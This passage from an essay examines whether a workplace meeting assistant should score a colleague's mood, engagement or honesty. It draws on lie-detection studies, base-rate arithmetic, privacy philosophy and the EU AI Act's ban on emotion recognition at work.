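| Smaller neural network, trained on the same collection | Transcript, sound and video | 83.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2VL, no examples | Video only | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-Video, no examples | Video only | 52.1% | 50.0% |

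The trial results are less impressive than they look because their labels came from the trials' outcomes. A guilty verdict does not prove that a particular statement was a lie, and an innocent defendant may lie about something else. GPT-4o also got its best result on the trials when the researchers showed it the most similar labelled clips from the same small collection. A meeting assistant would have no such clips of Martin lying or telling the truth.

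The models' explanations show how they could go wrong in a meeting. On the staged videos, the language model LLaMA 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 cases and labeled all 16 deceptive, though the speaker was telling the truth in 11 of them. The models also often treated "uh" and "um" as signs of lying. If Martin says, "Um, it should be more or less done by then," he may be accurately describing an uncertain schedule.

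In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) studied a situation closer to Martin's. They asked 1,042 people to write a true account of something that had happened to them, then rewrite it with lies that would gain them some advantage. Some wrote about missing a deadline at work and lied to avoid seeming disorganised. On average, lies made up only about a third of the words in a deceptive account.

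The best model, which the researchers had trained on these accounts, was right 64% of the time. A model that had reached 79% accuracy on three earlier collections fell to 56% on this one and missed 65% of the deceptive accounts. A vendor's accuracy figure from one collection is therefore weak evidence of how accurate its product would be on work calls.

These experiments used older models, and current ones may be much better at finding contradictions across a year of project documents. But if Martin would say "It'll be ready by the end of the month" the same way whether or not he believed it, no model could tell from that sentence alone whether he did.

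Researchers are now also trying to make models explain their verdicts. *DeceptionX* (2026) presents 2,320 videos, 1,221 of them deceptive, with descriptions of evidence and chains of reasoning written mostly by models, with some human checking. A detailed explanation may help the person asking find a mistake, but it could also make a wrong accusation more convincing. Miah and colleagues found that asking models for reasons did not consistently improve accuracy, and on the trial clips it made every model less accurate.

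### When most statements are true

In most of these tests, about half the statements were lies. If lies are much rarer in meetings, a far larger share of the statements a detector flags as lies will be true.

Suppose that 5% of statements are lies, and that a detector is right 70% of the time on both lies and truths. Out of 1,000 statements, it would correctly flag 35 of the 50 lies and wrongly flag 285 of the 950 truths, so about 11% of the flagged statements (35 of 320) would be lies. At 54% accuracy, it would flag 27 lies and 437 truths, so about 6% of the flagged statements would be lies.

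The general formula is

correct share of accusations = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − a))

where p is the proportion of statements that are lies (the base rate) and a is the detector's accuracy on both lies and truths.

| Statements that are lies | Correct accusations at 54% accuracy | At 70% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 11% | 32% |
| 20% | 23% | 37% | 69% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% | 90% |

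The 5% figure is an assumption. *Nonverbal cues to deception* cites estimates that some deceit occurs in 37% of phone calls, 27% of face-to-face conversations and 14% of emails. Those figures count whole interactions, so a long call counts even if it contains only one small lie. Lies should make up a smaller share of individual statements, though the share could be higher for answers to an awkward question about a deadline.

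The asker may also have a good reason to suspect Martin. If she already thinks there is a 30% chance he lied, a flag from the 70% detector raises it to 50%. But her suspicion has to come from separate evidence. If she became suspicious because he hesitated, and the detector flagged him for the same reason, she is counting the hesitation twice.

A verdict of "honest" also adds little information. If 5% of statements are lies and the detector is 70% accurate, about 98% of the statements it labels honest are true, compared with 95% of all statements.

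### What people do with an accusation

A weak lie detector would do less harm if people ignored it. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do. Participants each wrote one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend, and the researchers trained a language model to tell them apart. The model was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements as lies.

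Another 2,040 people then each judged one statement. They knew that half the statements were false and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The researchers divided them equally among four conditions: no algorithm, a prediction shown to everyone, a prediction available for £0.05, and the same offer but with the prediction withheld from those who requested it.

Without the algorithm, 19% of judges accused the writer of lying. This rose to 30% when all judges saw a prediction and 32% when they could buy one. Only 31% of the judges who could buy a prediction did, but 58% of these buyers accused the writer, compared with 20% of the rest.

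When the algorithm predicted a lie, 85% of buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of the people who saw the same prediction without asking for it. One possible explanation is that suspicious people are more likely to ask. In the condition that tested this by withholding predictions, 28% of those who asked made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was close enough that the experiment can't rule out a modest effect.

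Someone who asks an assistant whether Martin was honest is more like the buyers, because she asked for a verdict. She also knows Martin and has to keep working with him, which may make her more careful than someone judging a stranger. If only 5% of the statements had been lies, about 8% of this algorithm's accusations would have been correct.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found more resistance to AI verdicts. In their study, 373 people automatically saw a fictitious AI's verdicts on statements that included excuses for missed deadlines. People departed further from the AI's judgment when it predicted a lie, especially with high confidence.

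That caution did not make them better judges. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen true statement would get a higher honesty rating than a randomly chosen lie. The more accurate version of the AI scored 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. With the less accurate version, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, not a significant difference. Telling askers to use their own judgement is a weak safeguard because they may accept false accusations and reject true ones.

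### What would give a score some weight

To test this fairly, researchers could privately ask people before a meeting how likely they were to meet their deadlines, promise to keep the answers from their employer, and then record what they told their colleagues. If a participant privately put his chances at 30% and then assured everyone that he would finish on time, the researchers would have evidence of what he believed without needing a confession. They would still have to find out whether his colleagues took the date as a firm promise or as the usual optimistic target.

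The detector would then have to work on people and companies that were not in its training data, including people speaking a second language and autistic people. Its developers would have to report how often it flagged honest people as dishonest in each group, and at a realistic base rate of dishonesty. It would also have to do better than checking Martin's date against the project documents, which doesn't involve accusing anyone.

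If 5% of statements are lies, a detector needs 95% accuracy on both lies and truths for half its accusations to be correct. It needs about 99.4% for nine in ten to be correct. None of the detectors in these studies came close to either figure on statements like Martin's, so an assistant should not give him an honesty score, even with a warning that it might be wrong.

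## Does an inference wrong someone when the asker heard every word?

If the scores improved until they were usually right, much of the evidence against them would no longer apply, but Martin might still object. The asker could reply that he chose to say everything the transcript records him saying, that he said it to her among others, and that she has only thought about what she heard.

### What the call was for

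Martin can reply with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that every setting has norms for gathering and passing on information, and that breaking them violates privacy even in public. A patient expects a doctor to discuss symptoms with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she denies that privacy is a right to control information or to keep it from others. She argues that people care most that information "flows appropriately".

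Five things describe a flow of information: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is sent.

| | Martin's remark on the call | The assistant's answer about him |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Martin | Martin |
| Sender | Martin | The assistant |
| Recipient | Seven colleagues | The asker, and anyone she forwards it to |
| Type of information | When his part will be ready | How he felt, whether he was listening, whether he meant it |
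| Terms | The team needs a date to plan around, and a banner announces the transcript | The asker is curious, and Martin doesn't know |

Only the subject stays the same, so the fact that she heard every word matters less than it first seemed. But a new flow can still be acceptable. Colleagues talk about each other after meetings, and most offices accept the question "Did Martin seem annoyed to you?", but they haven't settled whether software may answer it. The theory therefore gives a clear objection to the manager who wants Martin's mood for his file, because remarks made to plan a project would be used in an evaluation. It gives much less clear guidance about the junior colleague.

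*Don't Look* (Munch, 2021), a dissertation on the morality of privacy, quotes a test from the philosopher James Rachels that helps a little. A fact about someone is your business if your relationship with them entitles you to know it, as a banker may know a customer's balance. Martin's delivery date is the business of everyone who depends on it, but trouble at home is not, even if it shows in his voice. Whether he disliked the junior colleague's presentation is somewhere in between.

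### Can a conclusion violate privacy?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 for a much narrower right. If a couple quarrel loudly beside an open window, a passer-by who stops to listen behaves badly but doesn't violate their rights. Thomson thought people could give up their privacy through carelessness, and that nobody violates it just by knowing something about them.

Rumbold and Wilson reject this view in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018), which begins with a case much like Martin's. In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar. People who signed up received an alert when the public tweets of anyone they followed suggested distress. The charity did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. It said that "user privacy is not an issue" because the tweets were public. It permanently withdrew Radar nine days after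 the launch, following an angry petition.

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have a right to a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others.
2. They can waive that right only on purpose.
3. Choosing to say something is not choosing to reveal everything that others could work out from it.
4. So a person who works out what a speaker evidently wanted to keep private infringes the speaker's right, even if every word was public.

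Rumbold and Wilson's main example is an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't realise that it reveals a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher spots the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he wrongs her, although she published the data herself.

They accept that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right if he met her at a party and merely tried to deduce the disorder from her stories. But they say nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion they can't help drawing, and the duty covers only what the listener has reason to think the speaker wanted to keep private. They therefore approve of detecting flu from tweets (in a project they advised) but not suicidal thoughts. They also think an infringement can be justified, for instance when telling the family that a sister has lost her job helps them support her.

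Under Rumbold and Wilson's argument, if Martin said "fine, let's just do that" to hide his annoyance, deliberately trying to uncover it infringes his right to privacy. If he told everyone he was worried, he disclosed the worry himself, so the argument doesn't protect it. Judgements about his honesty are harder to classify. Rumbold and Wilson exempt judgements of character, such as "Martin is unreliable", because other people decide whether somebody is upstanding or wise. But "Martin didn't believe his own date" is a claim about what he was thinking. They ask in a footnote whether calling out a lie breaches the duty to respect privacy, and leave the question open.

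Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. Someone who obtains information legitimately may, on what Mainz calls the Inference Principle, draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. For the asker, the argument would be:

1. She obtained Martin's words legitimately, because he said them to her.
2. She, or whoever built the model, also obtained legitimately the general knowledge needed to interpret them.
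3. Drawing a correct inference is an unobjectionable step.
4. Unobjectionable steps from an unobjectionable starting point cannot lead to anything objectionable.
5. So she does not violate his right to privacy.

The fourth premise resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which any distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just distribution through just steps. Mainz also applies the principle to software. In one example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, all about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, and it predicts from the truck that Jones votes Republican. Mainz sees no violation, even though Jones wanted to hide how he votes.

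Mainz also thinks Rumbold and Wilson ask too much of people. If Tim knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have to look away when Jones drove up, or put his fingers in his ears. If he reasoned too poorly to draw it, he might have to avoid learning logic. Mainz adds that people may be able to waive a right by accident if consent depends on what they communicate rather than what they intend.

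The objection about Tim's ears is a good one, but it applies much less to an assistant. Tim can't easily stop himself thinking, whereas an assistant writes a conclusion about Martin only when somebody asks for one, so it can decline without requiring anyone to suppress a thought.

The fourth premise also looks doubtful. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that collects the locations attached to photos and tweets somebody has posted, then plots them on a map. One location may reveal little, but together they show where the person lives and works. That person seems to have grounds for complaint even before a stalker uses the map, though Mainz could say that the wrong begins only then.

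Even if the principle is right, it covers fewer cases than a provider might hope. Mainz assumes that the inference is correct, but many of the scores are wrong. Mainz also accepts that someone may use an inference wrongly, or may obtain the original information by deception. If the junior colleague asked Martin how he was feeling about the plan so that she could have his answer scored, the principle might no longer apply.

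Munch compares statistical prediction to pointing an X-ray device at someone's safe, which can violate the owner's privacy. The usual reasons for objecting to the X-ray include the owner's interest in self-presentation and the danger that someone will abuse what they learn. Munch argues that these reasons can also apply to a prediction, even one that shows only that something is very probable, so there is no principled ground for condemning the X-ray and excusing the prediction.

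Mainz would answer that the person with the X-ray device took information the owner had locked away, whereas Martin handed his words over. That difference is real, but it explains only why listening to Martin was innocent. Munch's comparison is also limited, because a score that barely beats guessing reveals little about the person. The privacy objection is therefore weak for today's poorest scores and would grow stronger as they improved.

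Some philosophers go further and argue that merely believing something about a person can wrong them. Munch argues that people may sometimes have a duty to suspend judgement about others' private affairs, but admits that this requires controversial assumptions about how much control people have over their beliefs. Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, compares privacy violations to discrimination and argues that the wrong lies in beliefs based on illicit reasons. Concluding from Martin's accent that he was hiding something might be an example.

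These arguments support the claim that there is a reason not to pry into what Martin is visibly keeping to himself, though a good enough purpose can outweigh that reason. They don't establish the stronger claim that the junior colleague violates his rights by asking one question.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data others collect but very little over what others conclude from it. They stop short of proposing a ban, but argue that if conclusions shape how a person is seen and treated, anyone who draws risky ones should justify them in advance and let the person challenge them afterwards.

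The justification would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. A mood score for Martin's performance review does badly on all three. He made the remarks to plan a project, his mood during one call reveals little about his work, and the evidence for individual mood scores is poor. An interpretation of one ambiguous remark would be easier to justify, if the assistant admits what it can't tell.

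The junior colleague's question might not fall under the proposal, because Wachter and Mittelstadt define high-risk inferences in two ways. In their introduction, an inference qualifies if it invades privacy or damages reputation, *or* if it is hard to verify and is used to make an important decision. Later they join the same conditions with "and". Her question might count under the looser definition but not under the stricter one, because she isn't deciding anything important about him.

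They also ask for the justification before anyone uses such inferences "at scale", so that organisations can experiment first. Offering the feature to every customer is use at scale, even if each customer asks only one private question, which would not count on its own. The burden of justification therefore falls on the companies that supply and deploy the assistant, which have more evidence about its accuracy than she does.

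A relevant and reliable score could meet the proposal's standard without Martin's agreement, so the proposal better supports answering under conditions than refusing. Wachter and Mittelstadt also address a weakness in arguments from social norms by pointing out that a practice does not become justifiable just because people have come to expect it. If every meeting product scored people, Martin might expect to be scored and still have good reason to object.

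### The perceptive colleague

Anna was on the same call. She has worked with Martin for years and noticed that he agreed to the plan unusually quickly. When the junior colleague asks her afterwards whether Martin was annoyed, Anna says, "I think so, a bit." Few people would say Anna had wronged him. If the assistant reaches the same conclusion from the same words and tells the same person, Martin does not seem to have a complaint this time.

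This is the hardest objection to a default refusal because better scores strengthen it. Rumbold and Wilson could reply that Anna couldn't help noticing, whereas the assistant drew its conclusion on request. But it would still seem innocent if Anna had noticed nothing at the time and worked it out only when her colleague asked. Anyone who wants to treat the assistant differently therefore has to find another difference between them.

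The obvious candidate for a relevant difference is scale, since Anna can watch only a few people, while the assistant can assess everyone in every meeting. Mainz considers a similar case, in which Facebook infers the politics of people who never joined it from what their friends share, and sees no principled difference between many such inferences and the ones everybody makes about acquaintances. Mainz is right that scale adds nothing when one person asks one private question. But it matters when a provider chooses a rule, because the provider is then answering everyone who will ever ask. A model that misreads Martin's manner may misread it for every asker, whereas when one colleague misreads him, another often reads him correctly.

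A written answer makes a difference even when somebody asks only once. The asker will probably forget Anna's "a bit" by next week, while someone can forward a line from a chat to Martin's manager in seconds, without the hesitation in Anna's voice. But Anna could have put her opinion in an email, and a provider could delete the assistant's answers, so this difference comes from how people usually use colleagues and assistants and isn't inherent to either.

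The assistant may also seem to have more authority than Anna. Her colleague may know that Anna and Martin have quarrelled and can discount what she says, but a score of 3 out of 10 looks like a measurement. The experiments on lie detection suggest that people who ask for an algorithm's verdict often act on it, though others resist accusations from AI. This concern applies even to a single question, but only if the score looks more reliable than it is.

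Martin can't reply to a score he doesn't know about, or to a remark Anna makes to a colleague in his absence. But Anna will see Martin again, may ask him whether something was wrong, and can tell her colleague if she was mistaken. If her remark gets back to him, he can hold her to account. Nobody will check or correct the assistant's score, or answer to Martin for it, unless the asker takes that on herself.

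The remaining issue is delegation. Mainz's defence of inference rests partly on the idea that private thoughts don't violate anyone's rights. This protects Anna's silent conclusion, but asking a company's software to write one down is an action and needs its own defence. Mainz recognises that Tim's model does the inferring for him and still finds no violation. Asking Anna is also a harmless kind of delegation. But Anna still vouches for her opinion when the junior colleague repeats it, whereas a colleague who repeats a score she can't explain can treat Martin as hostile without anyone having judged that he was.

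So the concern about the written record partly holds, the concern about apparent authority holds while the scores are weak, and the concern that nobody is answerable to Martin holds even if they are strong. None of these shows that one private question seriously wrongs him, but together they are a reason for the assistant to claim less than Anna does.

The comparison with Anna also proves less than it seems to, because an assistant modelled on a decent colleague would sometimes refuse. Anna said "a bit" to someone with an ordinary reason to ask. If Martin's manager asked her to rate each person's mood from 1 to 10 for the files, she might well refuse, and most of her colleagues would think better of her for it. If she kept such ratings and read them out to anyone who was curious, people would stop talking freely around her.

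### If the score is false, and if it is true

A score doesn't necessarily harm Martin, although one argument for refusing is that a false score misrepresents him and a true one exposes him. A true score exposes nothing if he made his feelings plain, and a false one may do no damage if it only makes him sound a little more cheerful than he was. An assistant mostly avoids both problems if it gives two possible readings and says it can't choose between them.

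When an inference does harm, misrepresentation and exposure may be different wrongs. Both take away some of Martin's control over his image, which is what privacy protects on the account Rumbold and Wilson adopt. But a correction would answer Martin's complaint that an inference is false, whereas if his complaint is that the matter was none of the asker's business, a correction would only confirm that the asker was right.

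The link with privacy is also weaker when the score is false. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy. Munch considers a gay man who, according to misleading evidence, is probably not gay, and leaves open whether the man has lost any privacy. In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, Munch distinguishes having less privacy from having one's right to privacy violated. A burglar who opens an empty safe learns no secrets but has still broken in. Similarly, an asker who tries to find out what Martin is hiding and gets a false answer might wrong him twice, by prying and by misjudging him.

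They are therefore best treated as two wrongs, although one can lead to the other. To rebut being scored as hostile, Martin might have to explain that he had slept badly because his father was ill. The healthcare aide described a colleague in the same position, who revealed her pregnancy to explain her supposed negativity.

Separating misrepresentation from exposure shows why accuracy matters differently for the three scores. A more accurate sentiment score would misrepresent Martin less but expose him more, so part of the case for refusing would remain even if the scores were perfect. A false accusation of lying is serious, but Martin has a weak claim to hide a real lie from people who are relying on the date he gave, because reasonable control over his image can't include misleading them about something they need to know. A detector that worked would therefore remove much of the moral case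 against honesty scores. Engagement falls between the two. Colleagues can expect some attention from one another, but Martin hardly owes them an account of the ten minutes when his mind wandered.

### Working for one person and speaking about another

When an assistant summarizes a meeting's decisions, it rarely has to consider anyone but the person who asked. A question about Martin is different because the asker can't consent on his behalf, though her wish to know is still a reason to help her.

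A provider also can't always leave responsibility for the consequences with the asker. Munch cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who sees no deep difference between buying rat poison to kill someone and buying it for another person who you know plans to. A manager who asks for a description of Martin's attitude for his performance review has stated the purpose, and a provider whose assistant helps shares responsibility for the result. But most askers state no purpose, and most questions about a colleague's tone are as ordinary as buying rat poison to kill rats.

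Tomorrow the roles may switch, with Martin asking and the junior colleague being scored, so a fair rule is one they could both accept without knowing who would ask next. They might well agree to let the assistant help with a confusing remark, since anyone can make one or be confused by one, but they would have less reason to agree to ratings on demand. A manager can also do more with a score of Martin than Martin can do with a score of the manager. That is a reason to give more weight to the person with less power, and to do so by default when the assistant can't tell who that is.

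Rumbold and Wilson quote the writer Jane Jacobs on Joe Cornacchia, a New York delicatessen owner who kept the house keys of a dozen or so neighbours. The neighbours trusted him to look after the keys and to take no interest in whom they let in. An assistant with access to everybody's meetings needs the same kind of trust from people who never asked it anything.

The assistant can sometimes protect Martin by saying more about him, since pointing out an innocent reading of his words can help both him and the asker. When their interests conflict, the assistant should choose which problem to work on based on the asker's interests but, to protect Martin's interests, limit what it claims about his mind.

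## What European law forbids and leaves open

Most of the privacy arguments apply to Martin's words as well as to his face and voice, but European law treats them differently. With narrow exceptions, employers in the EU may not use AI to infer his mood from his face or voice. In the European Commission's reading, this ban doesn't cover mood scores based on a transcript. Other European rules do apply to the transcript, but their effect depends on the country and on how the employer uses the score.

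Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits companies from supplying or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main official explanation of the Act's prohibitions, but they aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

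### The conditions of the ban

The Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company places the system on the EU market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. Both the provider and the employer can therefore break the ban.
2. The system infers emotions. The Commission reads "emotions" broadly, so a product can't escape the ban by claiming to detect an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count.
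3. This happens at work or in education. Work includes virtual spaces such as a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job candidates as well as employees.
4. The purpose is neither medical nor safety-related. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It does not cover general monitoring of stress, or even a system meant to detect burnout.

The Commission also reads Article 5(1)(f) as covering only systems that use biometric data, although the article doesn't mention such data. It takes this requirement from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", arguing that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on such systems. That seems a reasonable way to keep the Act consistent, but a court could disagree, and the legality of scoring people from transcripts depends on whether the requirement applies.

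One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Martin's meeting. It describes AI systems that monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams by inferring emotions from voices and images on video calls. The Commission says these systems are prohibited even though employers would typically use them to build social awareness and prevent conflict. An employer therefore cannot avoid the prohibition by having good intentions or by presenting the result as information about the team.

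None of the conditions concerns consent, so the ban would still apply if all eight people on the call agreed to let the assistant score their faces. In this respect, the law is closer to Microsoft's block than to a default refusal.

The Commission allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect assessment, promotion or anything else about the job. The junior colleague might therefore be able to practise her presentation with software that analyses her own voice. The example doesn't cover using software to learn how seven colleagues felt while she was speaking.

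The law is less clear about clients on the call. The Commission says a call centre may track customers' emotions through their voices, because the ban protects workers. But a client who joins Martin's video call is also at work, and the guidelines do not discuss this situation. The ban exists because employers have power over workers, which suggests that it does not cover scoring a client, though the software would still have to avoid scoring Martin.

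### A smile is not happiness

Under the guidelines, software may report that somebody smiled, frowned, whispered or spoke in a raised voice. It becomes emotion recognition when it infers that the person was happy or angry. In the Commission's example, a television broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera.

So an assistant may tell a blind colleague that Martin frowned when Anna named the date, but it may not infer from the frown that he was annoyed. Retorio's coaching product is in a weaker legal position because, as EPIC describes it, it does more than list expressions.

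Engagement isn't among the Act's examples of emotions, but the Commission's examples suggest that the ban covers many engagement scores. A school may track students' gaze during an online exam to catch cheating, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. Employers may not measure boredom either, unless a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, for instance around heavy machinery. This article therefore allows an assistant to report that Martin had his camera off, but not to infer from his face that he was bored.

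The line between physical states and emotions can be hard to draw in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that signs of pain or fatigue can look like signs of emotion, and that the guidelines don't specify whether a mood counts as an emotion. If Martin's eyelids are drooping, software might be legally allowed to report that he is tired but not that he is bored, even though the evidence for both is the same.

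Reporting only a group's mood is unlikely to avoid the ban. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count it as emotion recognition when a concert venue scans individual voices, faces and movements to judge the audience's mood. A meeting product that scores eight faces and shows only the average works the same way. The Commission excludes systems that measure the general noise and mood of a crowd, because they don't infer any particular person's emotions.

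### Intentions and honesty

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions". The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out systems that infer intentions, such as software that predicts from an employee's facial expressions in meetings that they are about to resign. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too, as does the European Commission in one paragraph of its guidelines. However, the Commission doesn't define intentions, and nearly all its examples concern emotions.

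Honesty fits neither category well. Whether Martin believed his own deadline is a matter of belief, which is neither a feeling nor a plan, though whether he meant to deceive his colleagues is closer to an intention. If a court read the article literally, a detector that used his voice to judge only that intention might escape the ban.

Whether the ban covered a lie detector would depend on how the detector worked. If it treated a nervous voice as a sign of lying, it would first have to infer an emotion, so the ban would probably apply even on the narrow reading. The Commission also lists lie detectors among the uses of emotion recognition, though as a police tool. A detector that analysed only the transcript would fall outside the ban. The ban is therefore least clear about the honesty score, which could harm Martin more than any other.

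### The transcript gap

The European Commission says that inferring emotions from written text falls outside the ban because it doesn't use biometric data. Typing rhythm does count as biometric data, because it is a physical behaviour. An assistant could therefore rate the mood of a participant's chat message, but not by measuring how hard or fast they typed it.

The Commission's reasoning probably applies to a meeting transcript, although its example is a system that works out the style or tone of an article, not of a colleague's recorded speech. Once speech recognition has turned Martin's words into text, "fine, let's just do that" contains nothing about his pitch or volume, and the model would produce the same output if he had typed it.

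That argument is weaker if the transcript includes notes such as "laughs" or "long pause". These describe how Martin spoke, and the Act covers even obvious expressions when a system uses them to infer emotions. A provider that wants to stay clearly outside the ban should withhold these notes from the system when asking it how he felt. Read AI, which relies on verbal cues in the EU, avoids the ban if "verbal" means only the words, but not if it includes tone of voice.

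The law probably should not depend so heavily on this distinction. The Act's drafters justified the ban partly by the unreliability of emotion recognition and partly by the imbalance of power at work. Transcript scores are also unreliable guides to what individuals feel, and Martin's manager has the same power over him whichever kind of score the assistant produces. Microsoft's block on such answers in Copilot goes further than the ban because it covers text.

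The distinction has some merit. Martin has some control over his words but much less over his face, so a system that analyses his expressions can use things he never chose to communicate. This supports stricter rules for faces and voices, but it doesn't show that employers should be free to score people from what they write and say.

Some meeting tools combine the two kinds of data. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system whose main purpose is transcription but which can also infer emotions. The doubt arises because the Act defines emotion recognition systems by their purpose. But the Commission says "use" includes misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. If an employer switches on a feature that infers mood from voices, it seems hard to argue that the transcription feature makes this legal. It is less clear whether the provider breaks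 the ban just by selling a tool that could be used this way.

### What the provider and the employer each have to do

The European Commission applies the ban to general-purpose AI systems too, and divides responsibility according to who can best prevent the prohibited use.

The employer is responsible for how its staff use the assistant. When the junior colleague asks a question as part of her job, under her employer's procedures and control, the deployer is her employer rather than her. The employer can't excuse itself by pointing out that the provider's terms already forbade emotion recognition at work. The Commission also expects deployers not to bypass the provider's built-in safeguards.

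Her position is less clear if she uploads the recording to her own account. The Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, but a question about a work call is hard to describe as purely personal. Her employer may also not know that she asked it.

Providers must not supply systems that are reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. The Commission expects them to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate, and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms. But it accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know whether somebody is using it at work or for a medical reason. Such a provider may have to rely mainly on its terms and instructions. If it learns, through a report or its own checks, that a customer is misusing the system, it must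 act. The Commission doesn't want this to become general monitoring of customers.

This allowance helps the maker of a general chatbot more than the maker of a meeting assistant. A company that sells software for work meetings can hardly say it didn't expect people to use it at work. The company also controls the assistant's instructions and can see whether a question about Martin's mood comes with a transcript or an audio file. Refusing by default to infer emotions from faces and voices looks like a feasible safeguard, though the guidelines don't say an assistant must do so. They give the company no equivalent reason to refuse to infer emotions from transcripts.

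### Help for autistic, blind and deaf colleagues

An exception for medical reasons could help people who have trouble reading a face or hearing a tone of voice. The European Commission writes that employers may use emotion recognition to assist autistic employees and improve accessibility for blind or deaf people, and adds in a footnote that such systems could help them understand their colleagues' emotions. On this reading, the autistic asker could have the assistant tell her whether Martin sounded annoyed.

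But a few paragraphs earlier, the Commission says that "therapeutic uses" means uses of medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. If the CE mark requirement applies to every medical reason, the exception helps her very little, because meeting assistants and other tools that explain colleagues' remarks are not normally certified medical devices.

The Commission's guidelines can also be read more generously, as requiring a certified device for treatment but not for accessibility. They mention the CE mark requirement only for therapeutic uses and don't repeat it in their accessibility example. But they don't settle the question, and the Commission wants any medical use to be strictly necessary and proportionate. It suggests safeguards such as obtaining a written expert opinion in advance. Member States can also pass stricter laws that forbid even medical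 uses at work. A cautious employer might find it simpler to refuse all such uses.

Using the exception may also reveal her disability. Her employer would have to tell the other participants that an emotion recognition system was running. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the AI Act doesn't require this notice to give reasons, but that data protection law requires organisations to disclose them. On an eight-person call, a notice that mentions accessibility might let people guess who needed the system.

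She can get much of the help she needs without the exception. If she asks what "fine, let's just do that" probably meant, the assistant can interpret the words in the transcript. It can also report that Martin spoke quietly or frowned. She needs the exception only if she wants the assistant to infer his feelings from his voice or face.

### Data protection law reaches the words

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data of any kind, so Martin's employer can't avoid it by using a transcript. The employer needs a legal basis for analysing his remarks, and its purpose must be compatible with the one it collected them for. His consent will rarely be enough, since regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The employer may instead claim a legitimate interest, but it has to weigh that interest against his rights.

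Hungary's data protection authority applied this kind of test in 2022, before the AI Act existed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Budapest Bank was using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. The authority found that this breached several key GDPR principles, fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. It said that employees' interests had to be weighed separately because of their subordinate position.

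The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, although it paid particular attention to the risks of AI. Its reasoning therefore didn't depend on a special rule about biometrics, and much of it could apply by analogy to a transcript, even though the bank analysed voices. An employer could reply that reading a transcript is less intrusive, and the authority would have to weigh that too.

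A decision from Italy deals with text directly. Myndoor, an Italian company, sells a plug-in that analyses the language people use in Slack and Teams messages and tells those people how stressed they seem. Employers buy it, but each worker decides whether to use it, and employers can't see anyone's messages or individual results. Employers could request a weekly report on stress levels among the workers using it, if there were at least ten. Myndoor said only one company had received such a report.

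Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, began inspecting Myndoor in June 2025, after press reports that public bodies were using its plug-in. In its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), the authority took a mostly favourable view of the company's design and approved of how it kept individual results from employers. It found no proof that employers had processed their workers' data through the plug-in, and it didn't fine Myndoor.

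The authority did issue a formal warning that sending the group reports was likely to break data protection law, because it couldn't rule out that an employer would work out which workers a report described, especially in a small organisation. It told Myndoor to prevent employers from learning about the plug-in's users in any way, even indirectly. A threshold of ten users therefore did not satisfy the authority, and many meetings have fewer participants than that.

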